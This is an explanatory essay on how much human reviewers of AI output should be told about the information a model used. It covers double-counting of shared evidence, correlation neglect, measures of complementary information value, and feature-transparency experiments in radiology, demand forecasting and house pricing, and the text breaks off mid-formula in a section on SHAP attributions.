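# Telling human reviewers what information an AI model relied on

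## What can a reviewer add to a model's judgement, and what can they be told?

Human oversight of AI means having people check what an AI model produces and correct or reject it where it is wrong. Hospitals, public agencies and AI developers all use it, and European Union law requires it for high-risk systems. Reviewers help most when they contribute something that the model's answer does not already reflect. The people who design the review therefore have to decide how much to tell reviewers about what the model relied on, such as the data it received or the documents it found. This information might direct reviewers to what the model missed. It might also lead them to consider only what the model considered, reach the same answer, and be more confident in it than the evidence supports.

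For example, a chest X-ray may show an opacity, a pale patch where healthy lung would look dark. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) explain in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the patch could be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus from pneumonia, but if the patient has no persistent cough, cancer becomes more likely, because the opacity could be blood. CheXpert, the AI model in their study, receives only the X-ray image and returns a probability for each of a set of chest conditions. A radiologist usually also has the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Those records are hard to add to a model's training data, partly because US privacy rules require someone to go through clinical text by hand first.

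Suppose a model of this kind gives pneumonia a high probability, and two doctors review the result. The first looks at the X-ray, sees the opacity, thinks of pneumonia too and signs off. The second reads in the notes that the patient has no cough, so she corrects the model's judgement by lowering the probability and orders tests for cancer. The first doctor only repeated the model's judgement. That kind of check has some value, because it would catch the error if the model reported pneumonia on a clear X-ray, but when the doctor agrees with the model, it adds little to what the image already showed.

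The opacity is shared information, which is evidence that both the model and the reviewer have used. The absence of a cough is private information, which is evidence with predictive value that the reviewer has and the model did not take into account. The notes may well be in the same hospital's database, so "private" here does not mean secret. Researchers have several names for roughly the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues call it "contextual information", Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023) call it "unobservables" in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, and *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* calls it "side information". In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, forecasters are asked how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to allow for information that they have and it did not use.

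Some private information is hard to write down, which Holstein and colleagues suggest is one reason models lack it. A worker on a child-abuse hotline hears the caller, while the model uses administrative records. A teacher can see a student's body language. In other cases, the designers left out ordinary data. An algorithm that predicts whether a comatose patient will recover after a cardiac arrest may use only EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, while the physician also has other test results.

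A reviewer can also find private information in the input that the model received. If a radiologist notices a faint line at the edge of the lung and the model's output does not reflect it, that observation counts as private. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows for this. In its framework, one party can help another that lacks a piece of information, or that has it but has not fully used it in its judgement.

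### Who the overseers are

An overseer, or reviewer, is a person who checks, grades, corrects or approves a model's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk. This includes developers who watch for declining performance over many cases and compliance officers who enforce regulations. What people are told about the information a model relied on matters most directly for those who judge outputs one at a time.

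Many of these people are raters, who grade a language model's answers so that developers can train or test the model. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited online workers to fact-check single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The workers searched the web and marked each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not needing a source. A model trained on unreliable grades may learn to produce answers that look good but mislead.

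Clinicians become overseers when they use decision support, software that offers a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a patient. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist correcting an AI-written report. The role extends beyond radiology. In a study that the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) publicised, 220 physicians, including 88 in internal or emergency medicine, read chest X-rays with the patient's history and suggestions from a simulated AI assistant.

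Public agencies also have staff who approve or override automated recommendations. On some child-abuse hotlines, call screeners see a model's risk prediction when they decide whether a report warrants investigation. Holstein and colleagues report that screeners told interviewers they were unsure which information the model had and wanted the software to make this clearer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, observes that oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. Disclosure can't help reviewers check outputs they never receive.

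### What a reviewer can be shown

A reviewer can see five kinds of information about a model's work, separately or in combination.

1. Which inputs the model had. For CheXpert one sentence is enough: it uses the chest X-ray and no other patient information. Telling people which input variables a model uses, without explaining how it combines them, is known as feature transparency, and it is possible even when nobody can explain the model's inner workings. For clinical software that works from records rather than images, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends identifying the required inputs and pointing out values that are missing or corrupted in the case at hand.

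2. The sources it retrieved. Some models search the web or a document collection before they answer. The fact-checking assistant that Jain and colleagues built could display its search queries and results, along with passages it had selected word for word from web pages. Showing a rater this material without the assistant's reasoning, verdict or confidence is evidence-only assistance.

3. How much each input counted. A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to one particular output. In a model that predicts house prices, the scores might show that the year of construction pushed the estimate up and the lack of a paved driveway pulled it down. SHAP, the method that Guo and colleagues adapt, produces scores of this kind. For an image the equivalent is often a heat map laid over the picture.

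4. Its reasoning. Many language models write a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before or alongside the answer. The fact-checking assistant produced a more structured version, which split a sentence into separate factual claims and explained, with citations, whether the evidence supported each one.

5. Its verdict and its confidence. CheXpert gives both in a single number, the probability that a condition is present. The fact-checking assistant gave a rating and a separate confidence score. To get the score, the researchers ran the assistant 50 times on the same sentence, discarded badly formatted answers, took the most common rating and calculated what share of the remaining answers agreed with it.

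Inputs and sources point reviewers to evidence and let them draw their own conclusion. A verdict gives them the model's conclusion, and written reasoning adds an argument for it. Attribution scores fall in between, because they concern evidence but also show which way each piece pushed the result. A designer who wants to "explain the model" to reviewers can therefore affect their judgement in quite different ways, depending on which of these they are shown.

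### Access and use

A list of inputs shows a reviewer what the model had access to, which may be more than it used. Vision-language models, for example, take both images and text. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) reports that these models can reach the right diagnosis on medical exam questions from the written case description when a blank placeholder replaces the image. When the real image is included, a log will record that the model received it, but a reviewer can't tell from the log whether the image affected the diagnosis.

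An experiment can show whether a model relied on an image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) counts a model as relying on the image if its prediction changes when someone removes the image or makes it uninformative. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) ran similar tests on eight systems, including swapping in another patient's X-ray and covering the region a radiologist had marked. One of the eight answered yes whatever the image was.

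The model's own account is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about X-rays and other images without attaching them. The models often described an image in detail anyway and reasoned from the description. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and the ones the models wrote about real images.

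This matters to a reviewer because information that the model receives but ignores is still private to the reviewer. Suppose a hospital gives its model the patient's notes as well as the X-ray, and tells the doctor so. The doctor may reasonably assume that the model has already accounted for the patient's lack of a cough, and so not adjust for it. If the model ignored the notes, the lack of a cough then has no influence on the diagnosis.

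A reviewer has better reason to think a fact will add something if the model had no access to it, but the fact may still not be new. For example, a model that never receives a patient's history can pick up part of it from an X-ray that shows a pacemaker. In Guo and colleagues' framework, a signal may likewise add little because the model already relies on equivalent information.

### Double-counting and overtrust

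Researchers usually measure how far reviewers follow a model's verdict by the weight on advice. This is the fraction of the gap between a person's first estimate and the advice that they close after seeing it, from 0 (they ignored it) to 1 (they adopted it). A doctor who first puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, sees the model's 80% and settles on 60% has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. Whether 0.5 is a good weight depends on the case. It is probably too high if the doctor knows that the patient has no cough and the model did not take this into account. It may be too low if the doctor has only the X-ray to go on and the model is more accurate on X-rays.

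Overtrust, which many papers call over-reliance, means following a model when it is wrong, so that the reviewer does worse than they would have unaided. The comparison with unaided work is essential because people also make mistakes on hard cases without a model. Jain and colleagues therefore look at the cases their assistant got wrong and ask whether raters erred more often with it than without it. The FDA describes two resulting errors, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice or fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

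Underuse is the opposite mistake, giving good advice too little weight. People worry about both. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) noted in *Algorithm appreciation* that companies worry about employees and customers avoiding their algorithms, even while many people trust autopilots with their lives.

Another kind of error is double-counting, which means treating the model's judgement and one's own as independent evidence when both rest partly on the same information. A doctor sees the opacity on an X-ray and thinks pneumonia fairly likely. The model, working from the same X-ray, also reports that pneumonia is fairly likely, and the doctor becomes nearly certain, as if two separate tests had come back positive. Agreement among several models can mislead in the same way. *Beyond accuracy* cautions that agreement among its own model configurations is not independent evidence, because they all come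 from one model family.

Overtrust is a mistake about how reliable the model is, while double-counting is a mistake about how much its evidence overlaps with the reviewer's own. A doctor who knows the model's error rate exactly could still count the opacity twice, and one who understands the overlap could still think the model more accurate than it is. The two errors can also have opposite effects, as when a reviewer gives the model too little weight overall but treats what it reports as new evidence.

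Rules on oversight have so far focused more on a model's reliability than on what information it used. The EU's AI Act, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes it, requires overseers to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". A reviewer could heed that warning and still double-count. Figures on the model's accuracy would not prevent this either, because they don't show how much of the model's evidence the reviewer already has. The reviewer needs to know what information the model used, and then take that into account when weighing the model's answer against their own. Reviewers don't always do this, even when they know what the model used. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues studied had learned beforehand that CheXpert used only the X-ray, but they still double-counted.

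## When does the same evidence get counted twice, and how can one measure what a reviewer adds?

Double-counting can reverse a decision, as a calculation with odds shows. Suppose a patient is as likely to have a disease as not, so the odds start at 1 to 1. The scan shows a pattern that is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, which multiplies the odds by 4. The patient's history is six times as common in people without the disease, which divides the odds by 6. A doctor who uses both arrives at odds of 4 to 6, a 40% chance of disease. If she treats only when disease is more likely than not, she doesn't treat.

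An AI that received only the scan then reports an 80% chance, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the doctor takes this as new evidence, she multiplies by 4 a second time, gets odds of 16 to 6, or 73%, and treats. If she reads scans as well as the AI does, the right weight on advice is 0, however accurate the AI is, because she has already counted the scan. Averaging 40% and 80% would also have led her to treat.

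If the history had pointed towards the disease, double-counting would only have raised her estimate from 96% to 99%. So the error changes decisions when the reviewer's private information contradicts the shared evidence, and those are the cases where a reviewer is most useful. Over many patients like this one, the scan alone would be right 80% of the time and the history alone 86%. A doctor who combines them correctly follows the history whenever the two conflict, and is right for 86% of patients. A doctor who double-counts follows the scan in those cases, so she makes the same decision as the AI for every patient and is right for 80% of them.

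Multiplying odds is valid only when the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, knowing one does not help predict the other. Among patients who have the disease, a confident reading by the AI makes a confident reading by the doctor more likely, because the disease shows clearly on some scans and barely on others. Their readings are therefore not conditionally independent. The scan and the history may well be, and the example assumes that they are. The comparison should be among patients with the same true diagnosis, since two competent readers will often agree simply because both are often right.

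### Partial overlap

In practice the doctor and the AI make different mistakes on the same scan, so a second reading can correct a slip in the first. But it can't correct for a misleading scan, such as one where the disease doesn't show yet. The correlation between the two readers' errors, r, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

If both readers are equally accurate and their errors follow a bell curve, the correct way to combine their odds is to multiply them and raise the product to the power 1/(1 + r). The table applies this to the patient above, with each reader putting the scan at 4 to 1.

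| Correlation of errors (r) | Combined odds from the two readings | Chance of disease once the history is included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 6.3 to 1 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 4.7 to 1 | 44% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 40% |

The decision changes at a correlation (r) of about 0.55, so a doctor would need a fairly good estimate of r to act correctly. That estimate has to come from a record of both readers' judgements on cases where the truth later became known, not from an unreliable memory of past cases.

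The same reasoning applies to a panel of raters. When n equally accurate raters have errors that correlate at r, the average of their ratings is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. Ten raters at r = 0.8 are equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent raters. Adding more raters hardly helps, because this number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here.

A developer who shows every rater the same AI verdict risks raising r, the correlation between the raters' errors. Suppose ten raters have a correlation of 0.2 when they work alone, making them equivalent to about 3.6 independent raters, and seeing the verdict first raises it to 0.8. The panel's average can then be worse even if each rater is more accurate. The variance of each rater's errors would have to fall by about two-thirds for the average to be as accurate as before.

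Labels that echo a model are also useless as training data. Training typically adjusts a model according to the gap between its prediction and the label. If a model gives a set of cases an 80% probability and raters who defer to it label a random 80% of them positive, the gap is zero on average and the model learns nothing. If the raters instead label all of them positive, training pushes the model towards 100% although nobody has supplied any evidence. A label that agrees with the model after an independent check does supply evidence, because the check could have contradicted the model.

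### Do people notice the overlap?

Many people miss an overlap even after someone has explained it to them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found this in experiments where participants estimated a hidden number from several reports. In an example from an earlier version (Enke and Zimmermann, 2013), four computers produced noisy estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group of participants received these four numbers. The other group received 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, because three intermediaries had each averaged the first computer's 12 with one of the remaining estimates.

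The second group knew this rule and had a diagram of it, so they could work out that a report of 10.5, halfway between 12 and 9, came from an original number of 9. The best estimate for both groups was the average of the original numbers, 7.75. Averaging the four reports in the second group gave 9.88, because the 12 had influenced all of them. The median answers were 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

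In the online appendix to the 2019 article, Enke and Zimmermann score answers from 0 (fully allowing for the overlap) to 1 (ignoring it). The median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping reports and 0.05 without. Tripling the payment for accuracy made no difference, and neither did letting participants trade on their estimates in a market, with the true value announced after every round.

Participants corrected almost perfectly for a different distortion, in which the intermediaries multiplied independent estimates by 1.5. A hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries did and what that implied cut the median score for overlapping reports to 0.09. In 2013 Enke and Zimmermann attributed the error to a limited understanding of statistics. By 2019 they had concluded that most people could do the arithmetic but failed to notice the problem or think it through.

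This is encouraging for anyone designing a review, but the laboratory task was easier than a clinical one because participants knew the exact averaging rule and could recover the original numbers. A doctor can't subtract her own reading of the scan from the AI's 80%. A hint might make her aware of the overlap, but she might still not know how far to adjust.

Double-counting is also hard to spot from average results. In the 2013 paper's formal model, people who double-count are right on average, since the repeated signal is too high as often as it is too low. A hospital that checked only whether its doctors' estimates were too high or too low overall would therefore miss the problem. The errors are in the individual estimates, which swing too far, and in the doctors' confidence, which is too high.

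Agreement between two reports can be a clue that they share a source. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants signals about their own performance on an IQ test, and some of the signals were repeats. Participants underestimated how much agreement between signals raised the chance that they came from one source, especially when the signals were flattering. A reviewer who enjoys having an AI confirm her opinion may likewise not ask why it agrees, though the experiment did not test that.

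### Measuring what a reviewer adds

Guo and colleagues measure complementary information value, the gain an ideal decision-maker would get from adding one party's signal to what the other party's decisions already contain. This ideal decision-maker knows how often each combination of evidence and outcome occurs, updates by Bayes' rule and chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. If R stands for that expected payoff, the value of a signal V over a set of decisions D is:

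value of V over D = R(D with V) − R(D)

The formula starts from decisions because any information that people use should show up as variation in what they decide. When V is the reviewer's judgements and D is the AI's predictions, the formula measures what the reviewer adds to the AI. Swapping V and D measures what the AI adds to the reviewer.

In the doctor example from the start of the section, suppose a correct decision has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0. The AI alone averages 0.80, and the AI with the history averages 0.86, so the history adds about 0.06. The doctor who double-counts makes the same yes-or-no decisions as the AI, so her decisions add nothing. If she writes down probabilities instead, they add the full 0.06. She writes 73% when the history contradicts a positive scan and 99% when it supports it, so an ideal decision-maker who knew her habit could correct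 for it. Asking reviewers for probabilities can therefore be useful even when they combine evidence badly, provided that somebody corrects for it.

Whether a signal adds anything depends on the payoff. In this example, the scan adds nothing to the history if only correct decisions count, because it never changes the decision one would make from the history alone. It adds something under the Brier score, which rewards probabilities for being close to the outcome. When nobody can settle on one payoff, Guo and colleagues test whether one signal beats another across a family of scoring rules.

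Nobody has the ideal decision-maker's knowledge, so the measure has to be estimated from past cases:

1. Collect cases with known outcomes, and record V, D and the outcome for each.
2. Train a statistical model to predict the outcome from D and V together.
3. Train a second model to predict it from D alone.
4. For each case, find the decision with the highest expected payoff according to each model's probabilities.
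5. Score both decisions against the actual outcome, and subtract the second model's score from the first's.
6. Average these differences over all the cases.

The models need testing on cases outside their training data, or the first may seem better only because it had more to memorise. Their probabilities must also be calibrated, so that events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time. Even then, testing signals one at a time can miss some of their value. For example, if an outcome depends on whether two switches match, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both is enough. Guo and colleagues address this by averaging each signal's contribution across different combinations of the other signals.

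The need for known outcomes is probably the biggest obstacle. A hospital can often wait for a blood test to learn the outcome, but a developer who asks raters to judge long answers from a language model may have no better measure of the answers' quality than the raters' own grades.

### Deepfakes and chest X-rays

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value. People's judgements contained about 15% when they worked alone and only about 30% when they saw the AI's prediction. They could have done much better by copying the AI, so their main mistake was underusing it.

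*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, compared seven features of the videos, such as blurriness and darkness, to see what people had missed. Of the seven, a flickering face would have added most to people's unaided judgements and least to the AI's predictions, which already reflected it. Seeing the predictions only partly made up for people's underuse of this cue.

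People's judgements, however, reflected the presence of a person with dark skin more than the AI's did. The measure counts any feature that predicts the outcome in the data, including features a designer would not want reviewers to rely on. A high value alone therefore does not justify encouraging reviewers to use a feature.

Guo and colleagues compared radiologists' chest X-ray reports with five image models at detecting heart problems, using blood tests to establish the outcome. Each model captured at least 20% of the available information value that the reports had not exploited, and the reports added information to every model. The comparison probably understates what radiologists know, because software reduced each written report to positive, negative or uncertain, discarding most of what the radiologist wrote. Some of what the models seemed to add may have been in the full text.

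An AI with a lot to add doesn't always help people much. In a separate dataset covering four tasks, Guo and colleagues found that AI advice could have added most to people's judgements about art, where people also improved most. But the reductions in error on the four tasks were only 12% to 37% of the AI's estimated complementary value. The next section covers an explanation that Guo and colleagues designed using the measure, which highlights what people are likely to have missed.

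### Testing for expertise

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, test for this without modeling how the expert thinks. Their test pairs cases that are identical in every input available to the algorithm, randomly swaps the expert's decisions within the pairs, and counts the errors again. If the expert used only those inputs, the swapped decisions should produce about as many errors as the real ones. If the real decisions consistently produce fewer, the expert can distinguish cases that the algorithm cannot.

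Formally, the test checks whether decisions and outcomes are independent once the inputs are fixed. The definition used for double-counting is also a form of conditional independence, but it holds the true answer constant instead of the inputs.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine characteristics such as blood pressure and pulse. Physicians had admitted 86% of the patients, but about 42% of them all went on to need urgent treatment, die or return to hospital within the study's time limits. If an admission counts as a prediction of one of these outcomes, the physicians were right 55% of the time. Admitting only patients with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time. That rule would have admitted 98% of the patients who had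 one of these outcomes, compared with 99% for the physicians.

The physicians still had information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which the physicians had admitted only one patient and only one had a bad outcome. In 42 of the 44, they had admitted the patient with the bad outcome, whereas guessing would have been right in about 22. No algorithm trained on those nine characteristics alone could match this, because they are the same for both patients in each pair. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which a physician might ask about. These can worsen bleeding, but the score doesn't include them.

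The test shows that experts add something, but not what they add or how much it is worth. Identical pairs are also hard to find when the input is an image, so an evaluator can instead match patients on a particular model's prediction. This tests whether the expert adds anything to that model.

Another difficulty is that a decision may change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to college advisers, whose job is to change how students do. They estimated that in about two in three interventions, the advisers plausibly used information that the algorithm lacked to target particular students. The advisers' notes mentioned matters such as money troubles and personal circumstances. But they also proved that records alone can't establish this kind of expertise, so passing their test is necessary but not sufficient.

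### What an explanation can add

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves that an ideal decision-maker who has a model's inputs and its prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. A heat map, for example, only rearranges information the decision-maker already has. If the decision-maker has everything the model received, even the prediction adds nothing. The doctor was in this situation, so the AI's 80% should not have changed her estimate.

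Real reviewers overlook things, and an explanation can help them find what they missed or make better use of what they know. Anyone who provides an explanation assumes that reviewers have not already learned everything useful from the inputs. Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend checking this assumption first, by recording people's unaided decisions and estimating how much the inputs could still improve them.

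They reanalysed two earlier studies to show why. In one, people were poor at spotting deceptive hotel reviews without help. Highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so much of the benefit may have had little to do with what the model relied on. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements lacked, and accuracy hardly changed.

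The proof doesn't cover a reviewer who lacks some of the model's inputs. If a fact-checking assistant finds a web page that the rater has not seen, a quotation from it is new evidence. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker already knows how the model's predictions relate to all the other evidence, which a real doctor may not. Telling her that the AI used only the X-ray gives her no new information about the patient, but it helps her judge how far the AI's evidence overlaps with her own. Guo, Ustun and Hullman make a similar point about accuracy figures, which are the same for every case but can be more useful than a detailed explanation if they help people make better use of their private information.

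## Does telling people which inputs a model used help them correct it?

Telling people which inputs a model used helps them correct it in some tasks, and one sentence can be enough. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) asked people to forecast product demand using an algorithm that lacked a relevant fact about the products. Naming the algorithm's only input cut people's errors by a quarter. But a similar experiment with house prices produced no overall gain. The benefit probably depends on what people have already worked out and how cleanly the model's information can be separated from theirs.

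In the demand task each product had two features, A and B, and the true relationship was:

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B

The algorithm used only A, so its forecast was 131 + 1.6A. B was the participants' private information. A participant who knew the equation would add 0.75B to the algorithm's forecast. For a product with A = 80 and B = 100, the algorithm forecasts 259 and the best answer is 334. If B is 0, the best answer is the algorithm's 259.

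### Averaging with a constant weight

Balakrishnan and colleagues expected people to do something simpler, which they call naive advice weighting. People average their own forecast with the algorithm's, and they use the same weight every time, whether or not they have useful private information:

final forecast = (1 − w) × own forecast + w × algorithm's forecast

Here w is the weight on advice. Suppose someone has noticed that B matters but underestimates its effect, and her first guess for the product with B = 100 is 300. No average of 300 and the algorithm's forecast of 259 can reach the right answer, 334, so giving the forecast any positive weight moves her further from it. To reach 334, she would need a weight of about −0.8, which means moving away from the advice.

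The table follows this forecaster across three invented products, all with A = 80. She always gives the algorithm half the weight.

| B | Algorithm's forecast | Best answer | Her first guess | Her final forecast | Error of first guess | Error of final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 259 | 334 | 300 | 279.5 | 34 | 54.5 |
| 0 | 259 | 259 | 240 | 249.5 | 19 | 9.5 |
| −100 | 259 | 184 | 200 | 229.5 | 16 | 45.5 |

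When B is 0, averaging halves her error, but adopting the algorithm's forecast outright would have reduced it further. On the other two products, she would have done better to ignore the forecast.

A person's corrections can improve an algorithm's forecasts even when the algorithm is more accurate overall. Suppose that eight products in ten are like the middle row, and the other two are like the top and bottom rows. The algorithm's average error is 15, hers is about 20 when she works alone, and that of the half-and-half forecasts is about 18. If she used the algorithm's forecast whenever B was 0 and kept her own guess otherwise, her average error would be 5. She wouldn't have to get better at forecasting, but she would have to recognise the products about which she knew something extra.

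In the first experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products online, with the algorithm's forecasts available. As Balakrishnan and colleagues expected, participants followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. The researchers estimate that this bias raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Averaging the two forecasts fails here because they rest partly on different evidence. The effect of B needs to be added to the algorithm's forecast in full, and an average includes only part of it. Averaging often helps when two people judge the same evidence and make unrelated mistakes, because some of the mistakes cancel.

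The experiment also shows why general advice to trust an algorithm more or less is of limited use. Giving the algorithm a higher constant weight would help on products where B is 0 and hurt on the others, and a lower weight would do the reverse. Managers at a real company seem to have relied on a model too little in some decisions and too much in others. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of one product category in which managers overrode a model's stocking recommendations about 48% of the time. They made the right choice in 53% of decisions. In 38% they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they accepted its recommendation when they could possibly have improved on it. Their overrides looked more valuable when they used information outside the historical data.

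### One sentence about the algorithm's inputs

In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency by telling participants, in one sentence, that the algorithm used only Feature A, without explaining how it turned A into a forecast. Prediction error fell by 25% because participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm. Describing the algorithm's training data brought no significant improvement.

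Telling people that the algorithm uses only A directly implies that B is missing, but people given a description of the training data have to work this out for themselves. That may be why the description helped less, although the lack of significance could also mean that the effect was too small for the experiment to detect.

If constant weighting raises error by 20% to 61%, eliminating it would lower error by 17% to 38%. The sentence about Feature A lowered error by 25%, about what one would expect from removing much of that bias. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

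The sentence about Feature A contains no information about any product, so it must have helped by changing how people used the information they already had. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their formal model, the effect of AI assistance depends on what the AI adds to a person's own information and how well the person combines the two. Feature transparency can help people combine them better. If a reviewer has no private information, it can help only by making clear that she has no such information to justify overriding the model.

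### Adjusting only for what the algorithm lacks

Participants who know that the algorithm lacks B may still average, perhaps with better weights. In a third experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tried to move participants away from averaging by steering them to start from the algorithm's forecast and adjust it only for their private information. Prediction error fell by 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a mathematical reason to expect such an advantage. For a system that uses a person's judgement as an input, it compares asking for a complete forecast with asking only how far the algorithm should adjust its own. The proof depends on people's random errors. Suppose the algorithm already accounts for A but not B. Someone who gives a complete forecast must judge the effects of both. If her typical error is 30 units for A and 20 for B, and the two errors are unrelated,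 her forecast will typically be off by about 36, the square root of 30² + 20². If she gives only an adjustment for B, her typical error is 20. Without random errors, both methods would work equally well, because subtracting the algorithm's forecast from hers would give the adjustment.

Giving people more control over a forecast does not necessarily help them correct it. Feddersen (2024) tested three versions of a forecasting program that revealed different amounts about how the forecast was built. The transparent versions used time-series decomposition, which splits past sales into parts such as a long-term trend and a seasonal pattern. Seeing these parts reduced harmful adjustments. But when people could change the parts, their adjustments varied widely and were the most damaging overall. Feddersen concludes that transparency can overwhelm people who lack training in it.

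Participants were most satisfied with the version that was not transparent at all. A company that chose between such programs by staff preference could easily pick the wrong one.

### The same idea with house prices

Holstein and colleagues tested a similar message in a task with more inputs. They recruited 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of houses from eight features, such as the year of construction. A model gave its own prediction for each house, but it lacked three of the features: the number of full baths, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish. Without them, its accuracy was 70%, compared with 81% for a version with all eight.

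Each person predicted prices for 24 houses. For the first 12, they learned the true price right after each prediction, so they could see how far off they and the model had been. They got no feedback on the last 12, which Holstein and colleagues used to measure performance. One group received no message about the features the model lacked. A second group learned at the start which three features these were. A third group got the same message, plus a reminder beside every house with the three features highlighted in yellow. Half of the houses needed a higher price than the model's and half needed a lower one, so nobody could succeed by always going higher.

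People in every group predicted prices more accurately than the model did, but the messages did not significantly improve on having no message:

| Message about the missing features | How much closer than the model to the true price, on average |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start only | $15,560 |
| At the start and beside every house | $20,226 |

The message at the start made predictions slightly worse among the 492 people who had spent less time browsing houses for sale, though the effect barely reached statistical significance. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the message lowered their trust in the model without showing them how to use it better. The reminders seem to have prevented this, perhaps because they limited people's doubts to three specific features.

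The reminders changed how people made their predictions but hardly changed their accuracy. Many of the 172 more experienced people had relied on their own reading of all the features and largely ignored the model. One, who knew that the model lacked information, wrote that its predictions "did not help my own predictions at all". With constant reminders, experienced people's predictions followed the model's prediction and the missing features much more closely. Less experienced people gave more weight to the rating of materials and finish, the most informative of the three.

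The message worked well in the demand task but did little here, most likely because people didn't need it. All three groups learned to use the bathrooms and the rating, and 80% of participants mentioned at least one of the missing features when describing their approach afterwards. With eight features and immediate feedback, people can discover that the model's prices are too low for well-finished houses without knowing why. Holstein and colleagues point out that call screeners on child-abuse hotlines have hundreds of features to consider and often get no prompt feedback. A message about what the model lacks might help them more, but this experiment can't confirm that.

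### What a model can infer about the inputs it lacks

House prices also raise a difficulty that the demand task avoids. A house-price model can partly account for a feature it never receives, just as a model can pick up part of a patient's history from a pacemaker on an X-ray. For example, newer houses may tend to have better finishes. A model that receives only the year of construction will then predict higher prices for newer houses, and part of that increase will be due to the finish.

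The demand equation can show what this does to the right adjustment. Suppose now that products with a high A also tend to have a high B, and that B averages 60 among products with A = 80. An algorithm trained on past demand and A alone would learn to forecast 304 for such products, which is 131 + 1.6 × 80 plus the effect of a typical B, 0.75 × 60. For a product with a B of 100 the best answer is still 334, so the forecaster should add only 30. In general:

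right adjustment = effect of the missing feature × (its actual value − the value one would expect from the model's inputs)

Someone who added the full 75 would get 379, which is 45 too high, because she would have counted the typical part of B twice. The sentence "the algorithm uses only Feature A" is still true, but she couldn't tell from it that she was double counting.

One participant in the house-price experiment used roughly the right method. They started from the model's prediction, "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the missing features, and moved the price up or down from there. Ideally, they would compare those features with the average among similar houses, since an average finish for a new house may be a very good finish for an old one.

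Holstein and colleagues withheld the three features that best predicted prices on their own. One of them, the type of heating, added little because the model's other inputs already reflected most of the same information. Including it improved accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 points for the rating of materials and finish. Adjusting heavily for heating would therefore have been double-counting. People didn't do this, and only 4% said they had considered heating. However, this was a weak test because 10 of the 12 houses in the training phase had the same type of heating, so people had little temptation to adjust for it.

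Designers need data on a missing feature to find out how much of it a model has already inferred, but models often lack a feature because nobody records it. For example, a hospital that tells doctors "the model does not have the patient's history" can't easily say how much of that history shows up on the X-ray.

### Highlighting what the model adds

Feature transparency gives the same message for every case. Feature attributions change from case to case, because they score how much each input moved one particular prediction. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, calculates these scores by asking how the expected prediction changes when an input becomes known. The answer can depend on what else is known already, so SHAP averages over every order in which the inputs could be revealed:

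score of input i = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [g(S and i) − g(S)]

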